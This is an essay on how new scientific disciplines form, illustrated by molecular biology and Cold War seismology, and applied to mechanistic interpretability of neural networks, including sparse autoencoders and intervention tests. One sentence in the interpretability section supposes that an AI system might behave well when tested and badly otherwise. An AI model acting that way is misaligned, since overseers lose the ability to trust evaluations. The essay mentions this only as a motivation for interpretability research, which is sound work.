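# How New Scientific Disciplines Form, and What That Means for a Science of Neural Network Internals

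## What makes a discipline, and what a science of network internals would study

An academic discipline, such as physics or economics, is a body of research with its own training, jobs, journals and accepted standards, which allow it to outlive the people who started it. Sociologists and historians of science have long studied how new disciplines form and why some attempts stall. Their findings are relevant to researchers now trying to build a science of what happens inside artificial neural networks, the programs behind ChatGPT and most other current AI. Engineers can build such a network without knowing how it arrives at its answers. Many people who work on AI safety want to know this soon because AI is improving fast, but new sciences have seldom matured quickly.

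### Ideas, fields and disciplines

Researchers form a field when several of them take up the same subject and read one another's work. A field becomes a discipline once it can replace its own members. In an encyclopedia article on disciplines, Hammarfelt quotes the social theorist Stephen Turner's definition, under which people with degrees in a subject hold the jobs that let them award degrees in it, and the universities that employ them exchange students. The sociologist Jerry Jacobs also requires departments in a large number of colleges, a test that physics passes but astronomy may not. Turner's test seems more useful, since astronomers have no trouble training more astronomers.

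The history of science took about forty years to become a discipline. Asterisk's *What do Works in Progress and Social Text have in common?* recounts how George Sarton, a Belgian chemist, decided that science deserved the kind of history that scholars already wrote about politics and war. In 1912 he founded the journal *Isis*, and he took copies with him when he fled to the United States during the First World War. Its early readers were working scientists, and its early articles often presented a newly found document with little analysis. Harvard's president, James Conant, later made the subject part of general education there, and history of science programmes grew as science departments expanded after 1945. By the time Sarton retired in 1952, trained historians were writing for *Isis* and reading it.

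These historians then gave up much of what Sarton had believed. They wanted to explain science by its political and social setting, whereas he had wanted to celebrate its progress. The journal survived the change. According to Hammarfelt, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin thought such survival was normal, because institutions can keep a discipline going through a theoretical crisis. Toulmin also thought that ideas can outlast their institutions by moving to new ones.

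Each institution does a different job. Funding gives researchers time to work. The Victorian biologist Thomas Huxley complained in 1874 that proficiency in biology was not sure to be "convertible into bread and cheese". The sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) quotes him in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* to show how few paid careers British scientists had. Journals let researchers build on work they have not checked themselves, because editors and referees have reviewed it. Training passes on skills, including many that nobody writes down, and research posts keep skilled people from leaving for other work.

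Academic jobs also influence what people study. The social psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1969 that ambitious scholars work on the topics their discipline ranks as central, and so neglect subjects between disciplines. Jacobs (2013), in *The Critique of Disciplinary Silos*, answers that Campbell never listed the neglected subjects, and that scholars often crowd into topics that matter to the public, such as education, which psychologists, sociologists, economists and political scientists all study. Jacobs has better evidence about whole disciplines, but Campbell's point still applies to a young researcher without a permanent job, who needs the approval of people at the centre of an existing discipline.

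The remaining job is to settle who counts as credible. Philosophers have looked for a property that all science has and nothing else does, but they have not agreed on one. Gieryn instead studied how scientists distinguish science from other activities in practice. He used the term "boundary-work" for the way they attribute selected characteristics to science to mark off some other activity as non-science. The boundary matters because jobs, grants and journal space go to the people inside it.

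His clearest case is phrenology, the doctrine that the brain has a separate organ for each mental faculty and that an expert can judge a person's character by feeling the skull for bumps. In Edinburgh around 1820, its leading advocate, George Combe, had a popular reputation as a scientist. The city's anatomists and their allies argued that his theory was too vague to test, that he appealed to popular opinion instead of to experts, and that he had religious ambitions. The philosopher William Hamilton ran experiments to test Combe's claim that the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, is larger in men than in women, and found the opposite. Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one.

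The anatomists won. Edinburgh University refused Combe its chair of logic, the Edinburgh School of Arts would not let phrenologists use its lecture halls, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let Combe form a phrenological section. The anatomists were right to reject the theory, but as Gieryn notes, they also had reputations and university territory to protect. Scientists later accepted some ideas of Franz Joseph Gall, the physician who founded phrenology, so the boundary had excluded some sound ideas along with the bad ones.

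### How a movement wins acceptance

In *A General Theory of Scientific/Intellectual Movements* (2005), Scott Frickel and Neil Gross treated the founding of new fields as something like a social movement. They defined a scientific/intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme while other scholars resist it. Resistance is part of the definition because researchers whose colleagues welcome their work have little need to organise. They looked at failures as well as successes and put forward four propositions.

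1. A movement is more likely to emerge when scholars of high standing have complaints about the main tendencies of the day. Harold Garfinkel had trained at Harvard under Talcott Parsons, then the leading theorist in American sociology. He came to think that Parsons's theory missed how people make sense of everyday situations, and he founded a school, ethnomethodology, to study that.

2. A movement is more likely to succeed when its members can get hold of key resources, such as research money, jobs and outlets for publication. Sociologists moved into the study of medicine and of poverty when funding for those subjects appeared, as Raymond Mack observed in a 1969 essay that Jacobs discusses. Mack found the point "somewhat embarrassing".

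3. A movement does better the more access it has to local settings where members can meet possible recruits repeatedly, such as laboratories, conferences and university departments. Thomas Kuhn, who became the best-known historian of science of his century, had a doctorate in physics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he first studied old scientific texts in detail because he was teaching in Conant's general education programme at Harvard.

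4. Success depends on how well members frame their ideas to suit the concerns of the people they need to persuade. John Tyndall, a physicist who lectured at the Royal Institution in London, wanted more public support for science in Victorian Britain. When he compared science with religion, he stressed that science was useful and rested on observation. Engineers could make the same boast, so against them he stressed theory and the value of knowledge for its own sake.

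Tyndall had practical reasons for changing his emphasis. William Gladstone, prime minister for much of the period, often argued that industrialists could pay for profitable research themselves, and Oxford and Cambridge cared more about intellectual discipline than about making money. Gieryn does not think Tyndall was dishonest, because science is both practical and theoretical, and Tyndall emphasized whichever side helped. The campaign seems to have worked, since by 1914 the British state was spending £2 million a year on civil research.

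*Mechanisms and intellectual movements*, a post on the Understanding Society blog, objects that the four propositions list favourable conditions but give little detail on how those conditions produce their effects in particular cases. The objection is fair, and the proposition about resources has a further weakness. Any movement that succeeds ends up with money and jobs, so their presence is weak evidence unless they came before the success. The propositions work best as a list of things to look for in a case, along with when each one appeared. Frickel, who also wrote a history of genetic toxicology, has said that single case studies do not generalise and has called for comparisons.

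### What a paradigm adds

Frickel and Gross describe how people organise around an idea, while Kuhn focuses more on what the idea has to be like. In *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn describes a paradigm as a concrete scientific achievement that is impressive enough to draw researchers away from competing approaches and leaves plenty of problems for them to solve. It also serves as the model for solving those problems. Students learn the same worked examples, so they seldom disagree later about fundamentals. Before a field has such an achievement, it is pre-paradigmatic. Rival schools start from different assumptions, and each writer has to argue for the foundations again.

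Research on electricity before about 1750 was in this state. There were almost as many theories as important experimenters. Some took attraction and the charge produced by rubbing as the basic facts, and had trouble explaining conduction. Others thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors, and had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion. Several people in the second group had the idea of bottling the fluid, which led in the 1740s to the Leyden jar, a device that stores charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar was the most effective argument for his version of the fluid theory, and most electricians accepted the theory. It never fully explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other, but it was good enough that electricians could stop debating foundations, choose which experiments were worth doing, and design special equipment for them.

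Kuhn held that specialist journals, societies and a place in the curriculum have usually arrived with a group's first paradigm. He added two qualifications that matter for newer sciences. First, his account of early disagreement excludes fields such as biochemistry, which formed when mature specialties divided and recombined. Second, he noted that having the institutions of a specialty had recently become prestigious in itself. Founders today can therefore set up a journal and a society before they have any achievement that their colleagues agree on, so the existence of a journal does not show that a field has a paradigm.

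### Acceptance and truth

Theories of this kind explain why scholars accept an idea, but they do not show that the idea is true. In an interview, Muehlhauser (2014), *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Frickel said it is largely mistaken to believe that the best new ideas drive science. He called good ideas "necessary but insufficient" and said that the ideas that win are the ones whose champions organise support for them. He gave the example of the American climate debate, in which people who denied climate change organised before the scientists did and blocked policy, even though the scientists had good data and a theory to explain them. But this example also shows that organisation can win support for a false claim, which is hard to reconcile with his view that good ideas are necessary.

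In the seventeenth century Robert Boyle used an air pump to argue that a vacuum could exist, and the philosopher Thomas Hobbes denied it. The historians Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer found that Boyle's experiments did not settle the matter at the time. The pump leaked, and the two men disagreed about whether experiments were a sound way to establish facts. Boyle won partly by inviting influential witnesses and circulating detailed written accounts. But he was also right, as Asterisk points out, and his theories have lasted, so skilful persuasion is not evidence that a result is wrong.

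According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kuhn thought that scientific disputes, at least in modern science, are nearly always decided by which theory solves more puzzles, and he rejected the view that politics and social pressure decide them. But he also denied that solving more puzzles brings a theory nearer to the truth. We can leave that question open and still ask whether work is reliable, meaning that other people get the same result when they repeat it and that its predictions are correct.

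Every attempt to found a science therefore raises two separate questions, whether the field lasted and whether its results were reliable. A field can do well on one and badly on the other. According to the historian Kurt Danziger, whom Hammarfelt cites, psychology absorbed areas such as personality and motivation because grouping them together helped the profession, but uniting them intellectually proved much harder. For anyone who wants to use a science to keep a dangerous technology safe, reliability is the ultimate goal, and lasting institutions help by giving researchers time to find and correct their mistakes.

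### What is inside a neural network

A neural network is a large amount of simple arithmetic. Software first turns the input, say a sentence, into numbers. Each unit in the network takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is to replace any negative sum with zero. With two inputs the whole calculation is

$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b)$$

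where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the inputs, $w_1$ and $w_2$ the weights, and $b$ a constant. If the weights are 2 and −1, the constant is 0 and the inputs are 3 and 4, the result is 2. Change the first input to 1 and the sum falls to −2, so the result is 0. The result $a$ is the unit's activation. The weights stay the same from one input to the next, while the activations differ for every input. Large models have billions of weights.

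A program, rather than a person, sets these weights during training. It feeds the network examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this a vast number of times. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

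A science of network internals would study how trained neural networks represent information and compute with it, and how they learn to do this during training. Its best-known branch is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour in terms of its internal representations and computations. Safety researchers want this knowledge because a system may behave well whenever people test it and badly at other times, and examining its internals might reveal the difference. Barez and colleagues caution that it is unclear whether current methods are good enough for this.

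In 2015 and 2016, researchers examined individual units in networks that process text and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Suppose that one unit's activation is near 1 whenever the text is inside a quotation and near 0 otherwise. The unit then appears to represent a feature, which is a property of the input, or of the model's own reasoning, that the network represents internally. So far the researcher has only a correlation. The network might contain this information without using it, and Barez and colleagues stress that researchers need to be careful about what they conclude from its presence alone.

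To find out, the researcher gives the network a sentence with an open quotation, forces the unit's activation to 0 and changes nothing else. If the network stops predicting a closing quotation mark, it was probably using the unit to make that prediction. She can also force the unit to 1 in text that contains no quotation and check whether a closing mark becomes more likely. As a control, she makes equally large changes to other units, because damage almost anywhere can spoil a network's output. If neither test changes the prediction, the unit may be irrelevant, or the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

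The quotation unit works with other components. Some components have to detect the opening mark, others to keep that information available as the text continues, and others to raise the probability of a closing mark at the right moment. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation like this one.

Most units are harder to read than this one. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, and a single feature is often spread over many units. Researchers commonly deal with this by training a second, smaller network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's activity in more readable terms. It takes the list of activations at one point in the model, $x$, and computes a longer list $f$, in which each entry is the strength of one candidate feature. From $f$ it then tries to rebuild the original list:

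$$f = \max(0,\; W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Here $W_e$ and $W_d$ are tables of weights and $b_e$ and $b_d$ are lists of constants. In a standard version, training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction. The other term penalises using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty. The result is a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active for any given input. Researchers then try to name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. The underlying mathematics is decades old. Barez and colleagues report that by mid-2024 researchers had used it to extract features from models with billions of weights.

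These efforts began in separate communities, some studying networks that process images and others studying networks that process language. Their work has increasingly come together under the name mechanistic interpretability, though the field's scope and standards are still changing and researchers dispute whether it has a paradigm. In *What Makes a Mature Science*, Slime Mold Time Mold propose judging a young science by its content rather than its institutions. They argue that a science begins to mature when it describes its subject in terms of entities, their properties and the rules by which they interact, as chemistry does with its elements. Features might be the entities of a science of network internals, and circuits might show its rules. They also warn that a name can be mistaken for an explanation, as when people said that opium causes sleep because it has a "somniferous property".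 Calling something a quotation feature has the same problem until researchers can use the name to predict how changing that feature will affect what the network does on text they have not yet examined.

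## Molecular biology: a patient funder, a shared organism and a summer course

Warren Weaver, who ran the natural sciences division of the Rockefeller Foundation, introduced the name "molecular biology" in 1938, fifteen years before James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA. Molecular biologists explain how cells work, and above all how they store, copy and use genetic information, in terms of the structure and behaviour of their molecules. Weaver funded the field early and for a long time, and writers on philanthropy often credit him with creating it. But its common experimental system and a quick way to train newcomers came from a small group of researchers who studied viruses that infect bacteria.

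### Weaver's programme

Weaver was a mathematician at the University of Wisconsin who thought that the biology of his day lacked good ideas and that the instruments and methods of physics could help. According to Mina Rees's *Warren Weaver* (1987), he told the Foundation's trustees in 1931 that biology would soon make the most striking progress of any science. He added that he was the wrong man to run such a programme because he had no training in biology, but they hired him anyway.

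Weaver's division had about $2 million a year, a large share of all the money then available for research in the United States. The Rockefeller boards had earlier put most of their science money into buildings and endowments. One board gave $16 million to the natural sciences between 1923 and 1929, but only 1.6 per cent of it went directly to research, according to the historian Robert Kohler's *The Management of Science* (1976). Weaver proposed to choose a field first and then look for the best people in it.

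Weaver's original plan also covered psychology, earth science and the structure of matter. But the Depression had cut the Foundation's income, and its president, Max Mason, struck out almost everything except what Weaver called "vital processes". The trustees also suspended general grants to universities. Weaver came to rely on medium-sized grants to individuals or small groups for specific projects, at about $6,700 a year, usually for three years. By the end of 1934 he had chosen 39 projects: 16 in biochemistry and biophysics, 10 in physiology and embryology, 7 in endocrinology and nutrition, and 6 in genetics. At the usual grant size, they would cost about $260,000 a year. Kohler thinks the shortage of money helped, because it forced the programme to form around a single theme.

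Most of these projects applied a physical technique to a biological problem. At Columbia University, Harold Urey, who had discovered a heavy form of hydrogen, worked with biologists and biochemists. A chemist can build heavy hydrogen into a nutrient, feed the nutrient to an animal and later find out which molecules contain the heavy hydrogen. In Uppsala, Theodor Svedberg developed the ultracentrifuge, which spins a solution fast enough to make large molecules sink at a speed that depends on their size. In Leeds, William Astbury inferred the arrangement of atoms in biological fibres from the way the fibres scattered X-rays.

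To choose people, Weaver had to know whose judgement to trust in eight disciplines. At first he relied on committees of outside experts, but as he gained confidence he sought out applicants himself. He preferred fields with some successes and obvious room for more. He kept the embryology programme small because he thought the field was not ready for physical methods, and he left most of nutrition to the government and the drug companies, which already paid for it. In biochemistry he passed over the older American leaders and mostly supported physicists, organic chemists and physiologists. He also offered grants of $100 to $1,000 to former Rockefeller fellows in their first jobs.

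Weaver put most of his money into biochemistry, genetics and cell physiology, which already had facilities and a supply of students, rather than trying to build a new discipline. In 1938 he called biophysics "an orphan subject", because able young physicists would not enter a profession that offered so little chance of a permanent job. New chairs, laboratories and training might have fixed that, but the Foundation was unwilling to pay for them.

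The programme had critics within the Rockefeller organisations. Simon Flexner, who directed the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research, argued during a review in 1934 that a central plan would tempt scientists to choose topics to win grants. He also said that physical and chemical methods were general tools, not a new programme, and thought it odd that mathematicians and physicists should dominate biology. One trustee wanted to spend a large part of the Foundation's money on a study of crime.

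Weaver had tried to win over the trustees by telling them that the new biology might lead to a science of man, including a genetics good enough to breed "superior men". David Edsall, a trustee and the dean of Harvard's medical school, supported the programme but thought such claims too optimistic. He expected a slow accumulation of knowledge that might become profoundly important in a few decades. Raymond Fosdick, who led the review and became the Foundation's president in 1936, kept the programme going on roughly those terms.

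In 1937 Fosdick moved hormones, nutrition and sex research to the medical division, which left Weaver free to concentrate on chemistry and genetics. The Foundation's next annual report had sixteen pages on "a relatively new field, which may be called molecular biology". According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the experimental biology programme ran from 1933 to 1951, and Weaver planned the Foundation's move into agriculture as government and industry began to pay for molecular biology on a larger scale. Weaver estimated that grants in experimental biology totalled about $90 million between 1932 and his retirement in 1959.

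### One bacterium and seven viruses

One of Weaver's grantees was Max Delbrück, a German physicist who had become interested in genes after hearing Niels Bohr lecture on biology. The Foundation paid for him to move to the United States in 1937, where he began studying bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The memoir of Delbrück in the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993) explains why phages appealed to him. A phage is little more than protein and nucleic acid, and about thirty minutes after a single particle infects a bacterium, the cell bursts and releases a hundred or more new ones. Phages therefore copy their genes faster than almost anything else a biologist can study. They are also easy to count, because when a diluted sample is spread on a dish with bacteria, each phage particle leaves a clear spot where it and its offspring have killed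 the bacteria.

Delbrück's main collaborators were Salvador Luria, an Italian doctor who had read one of his early papers on genes while studying in Rome, and Alfred Hershey, an American bacteriologist. Phages vary widely, as do the bacteria they infect, and each laboratory was using its own. When two laboratories got different results, nobody could tell whether one had made a mistake or they had studied different viruses.

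In 1944 Delbrück persuaded his colleagues to concentrate on seven phages, numbered T1 to T7. All seven infect the same strain of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, and the researchers agreed to grow them under the same conditions. This let one laboratory repeat another's experiment exactly or start from its results. Later discoveries used the same few viruses. As Asija and Teschke (2018) note in *Lessons from bacteriophages part 1*, Hershey and Martha Chase used T2 in 1952 to show that genes are made of DNA, not protein. Sydney Brenner and colleagues later used T2 to show how messenger RNA carries genetic information to the parts of the cell that make proteins.

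But the agreement also narrowed what the group studied. The T phages always kill the cell they infect. Other phages can lie dormant in a bacterium for many generations, but the group paid them little attention until André Lwoff in Paris showed around 1950 how this dormancy works.

### The 1943 experiment

A year before the agreement, Luria and Delbrück had shown how useful a shared organism could be. They worked at different universities but used the same strain of bacteria and the same phage, later named T1. If a researcher spreads many millions of these bacteria on a dish covered with the phage, nearly all of them die, but a few survive and grow into colonies whose descendants are also resistant. Biologists disagreed about whether contact with the phage made a few bacteria resistant or a few were already resistant because of a chance mutation. They couldn't look for resistant bacteria before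 adding the phage, because at the time adding it was the only way to recognise them.

Luria solved this by growing many separate cultures, each from a few bacteria, and comparing how many resistant colonies each one produced. If contact with the phage causes resistance, every bacterium has the same tiny chance of surviving when it meets the phage. The number of survivors per culture is then a count of rare, independent events, so its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) should be about equal to its mean.

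Now suppose that mutations happen while the culture is growing. The timing of a mutation then matters a great deal, because bacteria double in number with each generation. A mutation two generations before the end leaves 4 resistant bacteria, but one ten generations before the end leaves 1,024. Let $N$ be the final number of bacteria and $\mu$ the chance that any one of them mutates in a given generation. At $g$ generations before the end there were $N/2^g$ bacteria, and each mutant among them leaves $2^g$ descendants, so that generation adds on average

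$$\mu \times \frac{N}{2^g} \times 2^g = \mu N$$

resistant bacteria to the final count. Every generation adds the same amount to the average, but the early ones do it through rare jackpots. Most cultures should therefore have few resistant bacteria or none, a few should have very many, and the variance should be far larger than the mean.

Luria wrote to Delbrück with the idea, and two weeks later Delbrück sent back a full mathematical theory. As a control, they took ten samples from one large culture. These gave between 13 and 26 resistant colonies each, with a mean of 16.7 and a similar variance, so the counting method added little scatter. Then they tested twenty small cultures that had grown separately. Eleven had no resistant colonies, six had between 1 and 6, and the other three had 35, 64 and 107. The mean was about 11, and the variance was more than sixty times that.

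The bacteria had clearly mutated before they met the phage. Nobody could observe the mutations directly, but Luria and Delbrück could calculate their rate from the same counts. If cultures average $m$ mutations each, the proportion with none should be $e^{-m}$. Here it was 11 out of 20, so $m$ is about 0.6. Dividing $m$ by the number of bacteria in a culture gives the chance of a mutation per bacterium.

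According to the National Academy's memoir, later work found that nearly all other inherited changes in bacteria arise by mutation in the same way. But in 2007 researchers showed that some bacteria do acquire resistance through contact with a phage, by storing pieces of its DNA in their own.

### The summer course

Delbrück and Luria now had a good method but very few people to use it. The sociologist Nicholas Mullins wrote a history of the group, *The development of a scientific specialty* (1972). He thought Delbrück saw earlier than other scientists in his position that training doctoral students at the normal rate would not produce enough of them in time to sustain the momentum of the early discoveries.

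His answer was a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island. Its director, Milislav Demerec, had spent his career on fruit fly genetics but saw that bacteria and phages would be better tools. Delbrück organised the first course in 1945 and was the main instructor for three years, and it ran every summer for 26 years. According to the National Academies Press edition of the memoir, he designed it for biochemists and physicists as well as biologists. Students did the experiments themselves, and a physicist who had never handled bacteria could go home able to grow, dilute and count phages the same way as everyone else in the group. Short training programmes now bring outsiders into the study of neural network internals too.

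Mark Adams of New York University took the course in its second year and then taught it nearly every summer. According to the foreword to his textbook, he also wrote a review of phage methods and later included it in the book, so people who could not come to Cold Spring Harbor could learn the methods too. *Blue Skies and Bench Space*, a history of cancer research at a London institute, traces virtually every line of American molecular biologists back to Delbrück, Luria or Hershey. That seems too strong, since biochemists and X-ray crystallographers also trained students. But *Talking Science* (Pollock, 2004) credits the course with training many of the leaders of molecular genetics in the 1950s.

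### From a few researchers to a discipline

Mullins used the group to propose four stages by which a scientific specialty grows. He defined the stages by how closely the specialty's members work together, based on whether they only discuss research, publish jointly, share a laboratory or train students.

| Stage | Relations between researchers | The phage group |
|---|---|---|
| Paradigm group | Two or more scientists see a problem in the same new way, perhaps without knowing one another | From about 1935 to 1945, a few people study phages, mostly apart |
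| Network | Pairs and threes work together regularly and start to recruit | From 1945, the summer course brings in new people |
| Cluster | Members see themselves as a group, outsiders recognise them, and students gather around leaders in one or a few places | After Delbrück accepts a chair at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in December 1946, his laboratory and Cold Spring Harbor become the main centres |
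| Specialty | Institutions regularly train people and hire them into posts that belong to the field | By the early 1960s, molecular biology has its own journal, laboratories and departments |

The group's membership changed constantly. Harvey's *Social Research Glossary* (2012), summarising Mullins's work, reports that over 40 per cent of the members were physicists and that even most of the earliest members did not stay in phage research. The group grew because it recruited faster than it lost people, and those who left took its methods with them.

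Harvey objects that "the phage group" is largely a label that people applied afterwards, and that Mullins explains who worked with whom but not why their ideas succeeded. Harvey also thinks the four stages make the growth look too natural, when Delbrück and a few other physicists had deliberately moved into biology. Mullins says that most groups never get through all four stages, as I would expect, but his history of one successful group cannot show what stops the others.

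The lasting institutions came late. The *Journal of Molecular Biology* first appeared in 1959. The British Medical Research Council opened its Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge in 1962. European researchers founded the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO) in 1964, and the University of California, Berkeley, set up a department that same year. Weaver's old university set up a Laboratory of Molecular Biology and Biophysics, though *Development of molecular biology at the University of Wisconsin, Madison* (Halvorson, 2007) notes that dramatic changes to university departments are uncommon. *The Molecular Revolution in Biology* (Olby, 1990) reports that by 1968 a group of British experts had compared the state of biology to that of physics in the first 25 years of the century.

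### Did the funder create the field?

The Philanthropy Roundtable, an American association of donors, credits the Foundation with "almost singlehandedly rooting this new field". The best-known evidence is a count by the geneticist George Beadle in the late 1960s. Between 1954 and 1965, 18 people who had worked on some aspect of molecular biology won a Nobel Prize, and the Foundation had supported 15 of them, on average more than 19 years before the prize. Popular retellings such as FreakTakes' *Turning risk appetite into impact* misreport the 18 laureates as 18 prizes and treat the count as proof that Weaver's approach worked.

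The count shows that Weaver was not just backing people who were already famous, but it does not show what would have happened without him. The Foundation was one of the main patrons of academic biology in the 1930s, so many able biologists would have received its money whether or not Weaver was good at choosing. A better test would also count the grantees who achieved little and the comparable researchers who did well without the Foundation's help. Beadle, whose own early work the Foundation had paid for, counted neither. Weaver admitted in 1936 that a considerable part of his grants had so far produced more research without changing the kind of research being done.

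Delbrück wrote to Weaver in 1967 that without the Foundation's support from 1937 to the mid-1940s, he would hardly have been able to make his contributions to biology. This is plausible even if he was being generous to a patron, because he had been a physicist with no established career in biology, and it is hard to see who else would have paid him.

In 1982 the historian Pnina Abir-Am attacked the usual account, describing Weaver's programme as a colonisation of biology by physics that aimed at quick scientific progress. According to Vivette García Deister's *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología molecular revisada* (2011), Abir-Am accepted that the Foundation had sped up the use of molecular methods in the life sciences, but denied that it had directly created the discipline that emerged in the 1960s. García Deister agrees that steady funding between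 1930 and 1960 does not prove that the funder mattered to what came next. She extends the argument to the operon model, François Jacob and Jacques Monod's account of how bacteria switch genes on and off, which they developed in Paris around 1960. Weaver had some influence even here, since Monod had visited Caltech on a Rockefeller fellowship in 1936.

Four historians replied to Abir-Am in 1984. Robert Olby pointed to Weaver's support for Astbury and for the Caltech chemist Linus Pauling. Edward Yoxen doubted that moving technology from physics to biology had been so central to the programme, and John Fuerst discussed how to define molecular biology. I think the definition matters most. If molecular biology is the use of physics tools to study large biological molecules, Weaver was funding it from the start. If it is the study of how genes store and use information, much of the decisive work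 came after 1950, when governments were paying for more of the research.

The charge of colonisation looks weaker, because physicists evidently could not do the work alone. Several of Weaver's projects were attempts to study living things with spectroscopy, which identifies substances by the light they absorb or give off. A project at Harvard and MIT suffered because it had no active biologist, and another at Chicago suffered whenever it had none.

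Kohler makes a more modest claim for Weaver, which fits the evidence better. Many biologists already hoped to use physics and chemistry, so Weaver's idea was not new, and his choice of field owed a good deal to chance. He added a way of running many small grants as one programme, which by the late 1930s had helped produce a generation of biochemists who knew how to use isotopes and the ultracentrifuge. On this view, Weaver sped up the arrival of molecular biology, but the scientists themselves developed the phage group's standards and training. Abir-Am's later work is fairly close to this view, since *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology* lists her with Kohler among the historians who describe Weaver's dedication to bringing physicists and chemists into biology.

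The field still took a long time to form. The Luria–Delbrück experiment came ten years after Weaver's programme began, the field's own journal came after 26 years, and EMBO came after 31. The war interrupted some of this work, but Weaver's grantees also had advantages that many new fields lack, including established departments to work in and instruments that physicists had already developed. Even in the mid-1940s, according to *A Report on Scientific Branch-Creation*, scientists who moved into molecular biology from physics or biochemistry thought they were taking a gamble.

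## Seismology: a small science expanded to verify a nuclear test ban

Seismology, the study of earthquakes and the waves they send through the Earth, had a patron that needed results sooner than molecular biology's did. In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and the American government would not sign unless it could catch a country testing in secret. Underground tests were the hardest to detect, because a deep enough explosion releases no radioactive debris and only its seismic waves reveal it. Seismologists, who were few and poorly equipped, therefore had to answer a question of national security within a few years.

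### Seismology before 1959

Seismology already existed as a discipline, with observatories, journals and some university posts, but it lacked good data. The National Academies' *Early History of Seismic Networks and Instrumentation* describes a field that depended on a handful of dedicated people with few resources. At the end of the Second World War, most observatories had neither accurate clocks nor properly calibrated instruments. Researchers calibrate an instrument to learn how much ground movement produces a given wiggle on its record. Without calibration, they cannot tell whether one station recorded a stronger wave than another or just had a more sensitive instrument.

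According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), only a few tens of institutions worldwide practised seismology. They kept their records on paper and rarely showed them to outsiders. Pure seismology in the United States received about $0.7 million a year in national support. Seismologists also knew almost nothing about underground nuclear explosions, because the first fully contained one, the American test Rainier, did not take place until September 1957.

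### The Geneva talks

In July and August 1958, scientists from eight countries met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a nuclear test ban. President Eisenhower wanted the experts to agree on a system before the diplomats began negotiating. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had objected that experts could not solve a political problem, but gave way.

The experts had to extrapolate from a single test, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier explosion (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT). To tell explosions from earthquakes, they relied on the direction the ground first moves. This first movement comes from the fastest seismic wave, the P-wave, which is a pulse of compression much like sound. An explosion pushes on the rock in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every station. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, pushing towards some stations and pulling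 away from others. A clear downward first movement at any station would show that the event was an earthquake.

The size of the network depended on how small an explosion it had to detect. Two American physicists calculated that about 650 stations could identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 posts. William Penney, who led the British, suggested 160 to 170 posts, each with about ten seismometers, and thought they could identify 90 per cent of earthquakes equivalent to five kilotons or more. The conference settled on a version of Penney's plan.

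The agreement lasted about four months. The United States carried out more underground tests in October 1958, and in January its negotiators announced that the system would reach 90 per cent only at about 20 kilotons.

### Disputes along national lines

Soviet, American and British scientists met again in November 1959 to discuss the new data. The historian Kai-Henrik Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, used the verbatim records to show that each scientist's position matched his nationality. The Americans had recorded the tests with a seismograph designed by Hugo Benioff. The Soviet scientists argued that it distorted the signals and was not the instrument both sides had specified in 1958. The Americans answered that no existing seismograph, including the Soviet ones, met that specification.

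A dispute over magnitude had larger consequences. Magnitude is a logarithmic measure of the size of a seismic wave, so one unit means a tenfold difference in amplitude. Each side fitted a line relating the magnitude $M$ of an explosion to its yield $Y$ in kilotons:

$$M_{\text{US}} = 3.65 + \log_{10} Y, \qquad M_{\text{Soviet}} = 4.2 + \tfrac{2}{3}\log_{10} Y$$

For a one-kiloton explosion the logarithm is zero, so the American line gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet line 4.2. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so the lower figure means many more earthquakes that a monitor could mistake for a bomb. The Americans estimated 25,000 a year worldwide, and the Soviet scientists estimated 3,000. The lines cross at about 45 kilotons, so the two sides disagreed most about small explosions.

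Part of the difference came from the choice of stations. At distances of roughly 1,000 to 2,500 kilometres, the Earth's upper mantle spreads the waves out, so the signals are weak. The Soviet scientists left out stations in this range, which raised the average magnitude, while the Americans kept them in. John Tukey, an American statistician, said other statisticians would look at anyone who used the Soviet procedure "in a very peculiar way". Yevgeny Fedorov, the head of the Soviet delegation, complained that the talks were "boiling down to horse-trading".

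A relation that seismologists published in 1981 for the Nevada test site gives a magnitude of 3.92 for one kiloton, almost exactly halfway between the values from the two lines, so neither line was right. The American estimates of how difficult monitoring would be were much further off. Carl Romney, a seismologist for the US Air Force, told Congress in 1959 that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. Richards and Zavales report that by the early 1970s it was clear the number was about zero.

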